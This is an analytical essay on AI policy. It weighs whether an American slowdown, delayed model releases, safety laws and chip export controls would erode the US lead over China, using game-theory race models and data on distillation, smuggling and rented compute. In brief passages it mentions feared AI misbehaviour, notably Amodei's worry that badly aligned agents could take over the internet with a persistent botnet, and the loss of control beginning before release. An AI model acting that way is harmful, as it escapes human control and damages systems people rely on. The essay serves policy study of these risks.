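| How far the delay sets China back | Gap between public American models and Chinese ones | Gap counting unreleased American models |
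|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

In every row, the United States keeps at least its original total lead because its laboratories never slow down. But the public gap shrinks unless China falls back by the full six months. Chinese models would appear to have almost caught up, and customers choosing among available products would have more reason to buy them. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue, but not all of it to Chinese laboratories.

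The American AI Security Act would cause a much shorter delay. If a review took the full 60 days and China didn't slow down at all, a seven-month gap between publicly released models would shrink to five months. Americans would still have the military and scientific value of the unreleased model.

Delayed releases can't replace pacing, because they don't slow the growth of capabilities. They help against misuse but do much less about the dangers that begin before release, which are Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down. A government could combine the two, using delayed releases to make up for some of the lead it gave up by limiting compute.

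### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most AI safety laws aren't meant to slow development. Alexander looked at California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, which mainly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher pay at large companies, he put the cost of testing at $25 million, about a thousandth of his lower estimate of $25 billion for training GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1 per cent of training costs. Likely future demands, such as outside audits and checks on the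 location of chips, might add another 1 per cent. The United States could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times.

At 3.25 months per doubling, that difference is worth about three days.

He assumed a very high training budget, though. Bengio and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027, a small fraction of the sum he used. Spending $25 million on testing would add 2.5 per cent to a $1 billion run, and the same tenfold allowance for complexity and delay raises that to 25 per cent. The United States would then lose about one month of its lead before distillation, which is no longer trivial but is still much less than the full lead.

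Alexander also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten, so that each rule adds 10 per cent to the cost of training, and where there are ten such rules. Together they would multiply the cost by about 2.6, which is equivalent to a delay of four and a half months. A country would have to pass many burdensome laws to cause that much delay, but Congress could pass them gradually, without ever deciding to slow down.

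He thinks even the direction of the effect is uncertain. S.B. 53 requires companies to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, so it might help keep American secrets from China. He worries more about rules for people who use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires yearly impact assessments from institutions that use AI to make decisions. In his view, China expects to trail in models for about a decade and hopes to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. If so, rules that burden American hospitals and small businesses could help China more than a testing rule for OpenAI would.

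The same comparison can be made with chip sales. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress calculation that allowing direct exports to China would reduce America's compute advantage from between 10:1 and 30:1 to about 2:1. He and 80,000 Hours note that Sacks opposed safety regulation, or warned that every month counts, while pushing to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. This inconsistency suggests that some people who warn about losing the lead care less about it than they say, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

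### How long could a slowdown last?

The size of a country's lead limits both how much it can slow down and for how long. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and drops to half its normal speed. If China keeps its full speed, it gains half a month on the United States every month and catches up after 14 months. By then American companies have made seven months' worth of progress, so safety researchers have gained seven extra months. That gain equals the original lead, which is the limit Amodei describes.

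Now suppose that half of China's speed depends on America's. When the United States drops to half speed, China drops to three-quarters. It gains only a quarter of a month every month and needs 28 months to draw level, and safety researchers gain 14 extra months. If *L* is the lead and *d* is the share of China's speed that depends on America's, the extra time is:

*L* ÷ (1 − *d*)

The total time gained doesn't depend on how sharply the United States slows down. A milder slowdown gains less time each year but lasts longer before China catches up.

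| Share of China's speed that depends on America's (*d*) | Extra time gained before China draws level, from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months |
| 0.25 | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months |
| 0.75 | 28 months |

Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require *d* to be between about 0.4 and 0.7. That range is plausible, but nobody has measured *d*. Although the Institute for Progress found that distillation closes half the gap, that finding is about how far behind China is, not how fast it moves. The share could also rise during the slowdown as China gets close and runs out of things to copy, or fall as Chinese companies learn to do without American models.

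Five extra years would require a *d* of nearly 0.9. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, and on these numbers the United States could do that alone only if Chinese progress depended almost entirely on American progress. In Amodei's plan, coordination with authoritarian governments comes last, but a slowdown of that length would require that coordination.

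Events in late 2026 are beginning to test how dependent China is. American companies made distillation harder, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Reuters reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule, and one source thought the new rule could delay it into 2027. Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that the gap between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

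These reports suggest that *d* is well above zero, but they mix the effects of distillation and rented compute. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that limits on distillation mainly affect updates to existing models in the near term, while limits on rented compute affect the large training runs behind new flagships. An American slowdown would reduce only what Chinese companies can copy, not the chips they already use.

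A clearer test of how much China depends on American models may come soon. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027. Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long". If a Chinese laboratory manages this despite the new barriers, China is less dependent than ChinaTalk supposes. But large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are thought to have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so a few months of continued progress wouldn't be conclusive.

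### When AI speeds up AI research

All these calculations count every month equally, which could be badly wrong if AI recursively improves itself. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build the next generation.

If automation doubled the speed of American research and left China's unchanged, each month would add a month's worth of progress, at the old pace, to the American lead. A limit on automated research would give up that gain, so it could reduce the lead by far more than the compute example implies. China might also pass the same threshold during an American slowdown. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers lock in what they learn from each new American model just as AI-assisted research is about to speed up progress. MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accused of distillation, already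 claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. A Chinese laboratory whose models could do most of its research would need American models much less, so *d* would fall just when the United States most needed it to stay high.

This seems to me the best reason to doubt ChinaTalk's conclusion.

 

But automated research needs chips, and China has few of them. In *Why America Wins*, an older forecast, the AI Futures Project placed the crucial period of acceleration in 2027 and 2028 and expected China's main chipmaker to still be catching up then. As progress accelerates, moving fast also becomes more dangerous for the leader. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. As AI gets closer to improving itself, a lead and a slowdown both become more valuable, but a government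 can't get the full benefit of one without giving up some of the other.

### Innovation and theft

Followers may also innovate more when they have less to copy. Hindustan Times suggests that American laboratories may come to regret cutting off their rivals, and reports that Chinese researchers have doubts about relying on distillation. In Epoch AI's terms, a follower can overtake the leader by inventing but not by copying. A slowdown that pushed Chinese companies towards invention might therefore produce a slower rival at first and a more dangerous one later.

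Alexander finds this implausible, because researchers in both countries are already working as hard as they can on efficiency. He adds that if scarcity made laboratories stronger, strict safety rules would strengthen American ones. His reply works well against the idea that hardship makes people cleverer, but less well against the idea that companies would move staff and chips from copying to original research, which could produce results even if nobody worked harder.

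Theft is a more immediate problem for delayed releases. A company that holds a model back for six months keeps it from customers and distillers, but not from a spy who can get into its servers. The delay gives thieves more time to steal the model, and the model is worth more to them because there is no public version to learn from. One theft could erase most of the benefit shown in the table on delayed releases, at least until the next American model. A rule requiring companies to delay releases therefore needs strong security requirements alongside it.

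### Will any lead feel large enough?

Even a government that accepted these estimates might never decide that it was far enough ahead to slow down. In Washington, Qian heard several people argue for stricter export controls and tougher measures against distillation so that the United States would feel more comfortable with pacing. When she asked them how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei doesn't name a number either, but wants to keep the lead "as large as possible".

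Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Tests have shown Chinese models trailing for the past year, yet Americans keep hearing that China is catching up or about to win. She attributes this to what she calls the "but China" bundle, in which people treat China's strengths in talent, electricity, data, commercial use or open-weight models as signs that it will soon lead at the frontier. They often mistake a government plan for an achievement, or one successful company for a whole industry.

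She argues that China's strengths in talent and electricity would not matter much during a slowdown. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and the rest is of little use for AI without more chips. Data would not help much either. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and large Chinese platforms keep their content closed to outsiders, so developers in both countries begin training on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Specialised data matters more for later training, and the industry that produces it is much less developed in China.

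Chinese commentators also see a shared motive behind the two American positions. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Global Times is state media and has reasons to present American safety concerns as a cover for containment, but Qian's conversations in Washington give Ma's remark some support.

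Her argument doesn't prove that the worry is mistaken. Estimates of the lead differ by several months, some Chinese work may be secret, and a mistake could be hard to reverse, so it is reasonable to want a margin. But without a stated margin, every gain in the lead becomes a reason to seek another. Congress could avoid this by writing a minimum lead into law before any slowdown begins. For instance, the law could keep limits on compute in force while the gap on an agreed set of private tests was at least four months, and relax them if the gap fell below that. Opponents could still dispute the tests, but they would have to say what lead would satisfy them.

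## Does one country's caution make its rivals more careful or less?

One country's caution can make its rivals more or less careful. Rivals are likely to cut their own precautions if they badly want to win the race and a slowdown elsewhere gives them the chance. They are more likely to slow down too if the risk of disaster is high, they would suffer from it themselves, and they can see that the other country has slowed down.

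Rivals' responses can cancel the benefit of a partial rule, and the break-even condition for leakage doesn't account for them. Most research on this question uses game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models are useful for identifying when American caution would help and when it would backfire, though they can't predict what Beijing will do.

### A race in which the fastest team wins

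*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take.

- Capability (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Safety (*s*) runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete precautions.
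- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader took every precaution, the follower could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. To the follower, that risky win is worth about 0.7, while a safe win by the leader is worth only 0.4. The follower therefore reduces its safety, and the leader has to reduce its own somewhat to stay ahead.

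This stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.5. The follower could then win only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, and that win would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth just as much (0.5 × 0.4), so the follower has no reason to cut further. The leader wins, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

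| Leader's advantage in capability | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

At enmity 0.6, even a rule that halved the leader's lead, from 0.3 to 0.15, would raise the risk from 50 to 75 per cent.

A rule that makes the leader more careful has a less obvious effect. Armstrong and his co-authors didn't analyse such a rule, but their assumptions are enough to work out its effect. The next table keeps the lead at 0.3 and enmity at 0.6, and adds a legal minimum for *s*.

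| Minimum safety level | Winner if the law binds only the leader | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if the law binds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | Follower | 70% | 10% |
| 0.8 | Follower | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | Follower | 30% | 0% |

If a law requires a safety level of at least 0.6 from the leader alone, the follower can win with a level of 0.3, so the law makes a disaster more likely. If the minimum is 1, the follower can still win, but it only needs to cut its safety to 0.7, and the risk falls below what it was without a law. A strict national law could therefore make the world safer but cause the country that passed it to lose the race. If the law binds both teams, the leader can be 0.3 safer than the minimum and still win, because the follower can't go below the minimum.

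The 30 per cent figure is based on the assumption that the follower takes every precaution it can while still winning. If the follower neglected safety whatever the leader did, a strict law for the leader alone would be much more dangerous.

### More teams, more hostility and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities are random. A team gains less by skimping on safety when the maximum capability, *µ*, is high, because skill then usually decides the race. These results use their formulas with *µ* set to 2.

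| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed.

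More surprisingly, teams are more careful when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Teams that know they are neck and neck have the strongest reason to skimp on safety. This result weakens the case for governments sharing information about their progress, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption and modelled two states. Each state's performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety. The first state's chance of winning is:

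exp(*mk*₁) ÷ (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

Here *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably better performance wins. A state that is 0.3 ahead in performance wins 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because the same small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. When luck matters a lot, public knowledge of both states' capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy. States that turn out to be far apart in capability compete less, and the safety gained outweighs the extra danger when they turn out to be close.

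In the 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that America was far behind, so America built missiles in a hurry. When America learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A country that overestimates its rival can therefore start a dangerous race by itself, which is a reason to measure the American lead over China carefully.

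Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. Chinese developers can follow within months, which suggests that a small lead doesn't settle much now. Recursive self-improvement could change this, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

### Is a closer race always more dangerous?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller known lead can only increase the danger. The answer is more complicated in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, because states can wait and learn before they deploy a technology.

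If hostility is moderate or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology while it is behind, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. If hostility is high and the follower is nearly as capable as the leader, it is willing to take the risk while it is behind, and catching up lowers the shared risk. An American slowdown that let China catch up could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how bad Chinese leaders think it would be to come second.

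*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that sharing methods that make a powerful technology safer can tempt states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited, which can cancel some or all of the benefit. Publishing a new safety technique is still likely to help if rivals are already using the most dangerous systems, since it can't tempt them to start.

Most of these models end when one side wins. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause disasters too, and found that both sides invest less in safety because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers both possibilities for AI. In one, the first country to reach the goal ends the danger for everyone, for example by using its AI defensively. In the other, the follower carries on until it gets there too. If the second is right, beating China to a powerful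 system would not protect Americans from a later Chinese accident, which weakens the argument for rushing.

### When a slowdown spreads

People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this case by assuming that countries care about their capability relative to a rival's. Under that assumption, a country that pauses alone loses security at once, while the danger from badly aligned AI lies in the future, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum.

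Others call the AI race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) attributes this view to Katzke and Futerman and to Young, who argue that racing makes war and loss of control so much more likely that restraint by both sides is the rational choice. One country's visible caution can change its rival's best decision in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

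In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when each description fits. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that people can handle. If the more advanced company exceeds that level, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. The risk grows or stays the same as that company goes further above the level. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

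The result depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average rate at which all-out racing leads to disaster. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed, *α* the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

| Effective hazard | What self-interested companies can sustain |
|---|---|
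| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. When the companies start level, each is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. The leader gains from slowing down only if the rival slows too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader does slightly worse than if it had never slowed (0.3396 against 0.3448).

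Above the upper limit, slowing down briefly is worthwhile even if the rival never does, because avoiding the danger for a while is worth more than the lost ground. Below the lower limit, a company that expects its rival to pace does better by racing ahead. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

In this model, the follower races until it catches up, and the two pace together only after that. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to slow down and keep the American lead as large as possible. If China behaved like the follower, the United States would have to give up its lead before China had a reason to hold back. But the model leaves out a follower that fears disaster for its own people, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the companies cared about more than lost profits.

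Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle range. If a company can develop a model for months before anyone else finds out, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Delayed releases may protect the American lead from copying, but the secrecy could make China less willing to trust an American slowdown. Giving inspectors access to unreleased models would reduce this problem.

A little experimental evidence suggests that people match each other's caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a development race in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one but increased the player's own risk of a setback. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the two fullest analyses, which covered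 338 people. A rival's safe choice made players more likely to switch to safe play. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of those two analyses.

These findings were exploratory and came after the data failed to support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. The players also risked only their own winnings, so nobody had a reason to fear a rival's accident. The experiment is modest evidence that caution can spread, but we can infer little from it about how governments would act.

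### Weak rules within one supply chain

A rule can also make regulated companies less careful if it lets one of them leave safety work to another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a company that builds a general-purpose AI model (the generalist) and one that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine (the specialist).

The regulator moves first and sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. The generalist builds the model and chooses how much to spend on its safety. The specialist goes last and can make the product even safer. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table gives the results if they split the revenue equally.

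| Rule | Safety after the generalist's work | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If a rule requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, the generalist can rely on that minimum and stops spending on safety. The specialist then does just enough to comply, so the product's safety falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any split of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule for the specialist has this effect.

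Stronger rules for both companies double the level of safety and raise both companies' profits. The companies couldn't achieve this with an informal promise. Once the generalist had raised safety to 0.50, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by raising it to 1. The generalist can foresee this, so it wouldn't spend the extra money. A law makes both promises believable, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

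This model covers one regulated supply chain, not rival countries, so it doesn't predict that a weak American law would make Chinese developers less careful. It is more useful as a warning about putting duties on the institutions that use AI, as laws like Colorado's do, without a rule that also covers the developers who supply it.

### Does China develop AI without restraint?

China already regulates AI products more heavily than the US federal government does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require lawfully obtained training data and forbid content that threatens the state. Companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical document from 2024 lists 31 risks to check for, including political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It calls for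 a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

But most of these rules concern what an AI product tells the public. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to people in mainland China. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally without triggering the security assessment, even though loss of control could begin at that stage. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government standards committee updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but companies don't have to follow it.

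At the end of 2025, Chinese companies also lagged behind American ones in publishing frontier safety policies. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, agreeing to publish which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would respond. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge on safety testing and transparency. Yet METR's 2025 comparison of published frontier safety policies covered 12 companies, none of them Chinese. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, did publish a detailed framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation.

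China restricts public chatbots but places fewer limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities. Beijing controls political content for its own reasons and would probably keep doing so however cautious the United States became. Testing for weapons risks or loss of control is more likely to depend on the race between the two countries, because it takes time and brings a developer few customers.

There is no direct evidence of how Chinese developers respond when American ones become more careful. Abiri thinks that when each government deregulates to get ahead, both end up less safe. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned of losing the race to China, but it never became law. China's decision to drop blanket licensing from its 2023 rules may reflect similar pressure. But in both cases the pressure came from fear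 of a fast rival, not from learning that a rival had slowed down. If that fear weakens regulation, an American slowdown that China could verify should relieve some of the pressure. It would also give Chinese developers their best chance yet to take the lead, and the models differ on which effect would be stronger.

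## What do export controls add, and what do they cost?

Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or services abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to try to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make those chips, out of China. These controls are themselves a partial measure, and some restricted goods still reach China. The controls also affect how much Congress can ask of American developers, because a country with a larger lead can delay longer without falling behind.

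### How US law reaches factories in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires companies to get a licence before sending China equipment for making advanced chips, or chips that exceed its performance limits. BIS judges chips mainly by their total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. BIS also looks at a chip's performance density, which is this score divided by the chip's area.

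TSMC makes nearly all of these chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only American-made goods would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to foreign-made goods if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment, as every maker of the most advanced chips does. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to sell such a chip to a Chinese customer. The chip stays under US law even after another company builds it into a server abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

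A factory that disobeyed could lose its American equipment. This threat works because so few companies can make these chips. If dozens could, some would manage without American tools and sell to China. In December 2024 the US offered exemptions to countries that matched its controls, such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies also supply chip factories, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

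### The rules since 2022

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered Chinese civilian companies as well as the military. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that a ban on military buyers alone would have achieved little, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its armed forces access to the best commercial technology.

These rules relied heavily on limiting how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which sellers could easily work around, and their drafters underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, although the controls had set a threshold of 14 to 16 nanometres (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats the phone as the most dramatic sign that the US government had underestimated China's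 ability to get around technical limits.

That October, BIS replaced the speed test with one based on performance density, extended the controls to more kinds of equipment, and expanded its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop indirect shipments, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it restricted exports to another 140 companies and organisations.

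The most ambitious rule was the Biden administration's last, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with 18 countries in the most favoured group, and controlled the weights of advanced AI models. Companies had to comply by 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026.

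Meanwhile, the United States made older chips easier to sell to China. Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that export licences would be denied with case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half of shipments to American customers, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

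Few H200s arrived at first. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. For much of 2026, then, the Chinese government restricted these imports more than the US government did. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s, without explaining why. In the previous quarter it had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips.

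### Renting instead of buying

The October 2023 rules barred anyone from sending an advanced chip to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but they didn't cover renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese companies.

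A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers most of this business. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the site gives a Chinese company access to chips with a total score above 12 million, or about 750 H100s. That is less than 1 per cent of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The rule counts linked data centres together and can apply to chips already installed. Operators that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The main exclusion is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows.

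Most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless they belong to American companies. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved organisations, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

A company could challenge the rule in court. BIS once advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The agency had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and later passed a revised one (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). BIS now maintains that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal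 since 2023, though people have built data centres for that purpose.

### How much gets through?

Leakage from chip controls is the computing power that Chinese developers obtain despite the controls or build to replace what they can't buy. Smuggling is the only form of leakage with a proper estimate.

| Route | Best available estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000 (Epoch AI) | Very wide range |
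| Rental abroad | No total; one market forecast implies tens of billions of dollars of chips a year | The forecast includes chips for customers outside China |
| Stockpiles | No total; individual companies only | Companies don't publish what they hold |
| Domestic chips | Less than 4% as much AI compute from Huawei as from Nvidia in 2026 (Epoch AI) | A forecast, and for one company |

Without the smuggled chips, a seven-to-one American advantage would be a little over ten to one at the median estimate. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, the increase would add about two months to the American lead, before accounting for distillation.

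Enforcement has been cheap so far. The AI Futures Project puts BIS's annual budget at $200 million and cites a CNAS proposal to spend $57 million more, including $12 million on a chip registry and random inspections. Recent cases suggest that inspectors would have a lot to examine. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that banned Blackwell chips were also found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

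Renting chips abroad may be the largest route around the controls. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Alibaba and ByteDance trained more of their models abroad after the US restricted another Nvidia chip in April 2025, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*.

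The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were worth $9.6 billion a year at their latest quarterly rate. If even half of the forecast loss comes from chips for Chinese renters, those chips would have brought in at least twice as much revenue as the licensed sales.

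The AI Futures Project thinks DeepSeek succeeded because it stockpiled a large number of chips just before export controls began. It also thinks the company's costs were more likely $1.6 billion than the $6 million in early reports. A stockpile loses value each year as newer chips come out, so stockpiling should undermine the controls less over time if no new chips arrive.

Chinese chips are a poor substitute for now. DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, which delayed the model's release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). One of Huawei's large server systems needed about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's for the same performance, which the AI Futures Project thinks might double the manufacturing cost.

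A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. This is evidence that Chinese developers got access to the chips despite export controls. But smuggled and rented chips would presumably leave the same patterns, so the study can't show whether smuggling or renting matters more.

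### What have the controls done to Chinese AI?

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without the controls, so a company with a fixed budget could buy 37.5 per cent less. At 3.25 months per doubling, this equals about two months of progress, before accounting for distillation. The 60 per cent figure is modelled, because nobody can observe a China without the controls, and it dates from before the rental rule.

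The AI Futures Project also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. With prices 60 per cent higher as well, they would get less than a sixth as much compute. Measured in doublings, lower spending accounts for about three-quarters of that gap and higher prices for the rest. But some Chinese companies may have spent less because they couldn't get the chips they wanted, in which case the controls account for more of the gap.

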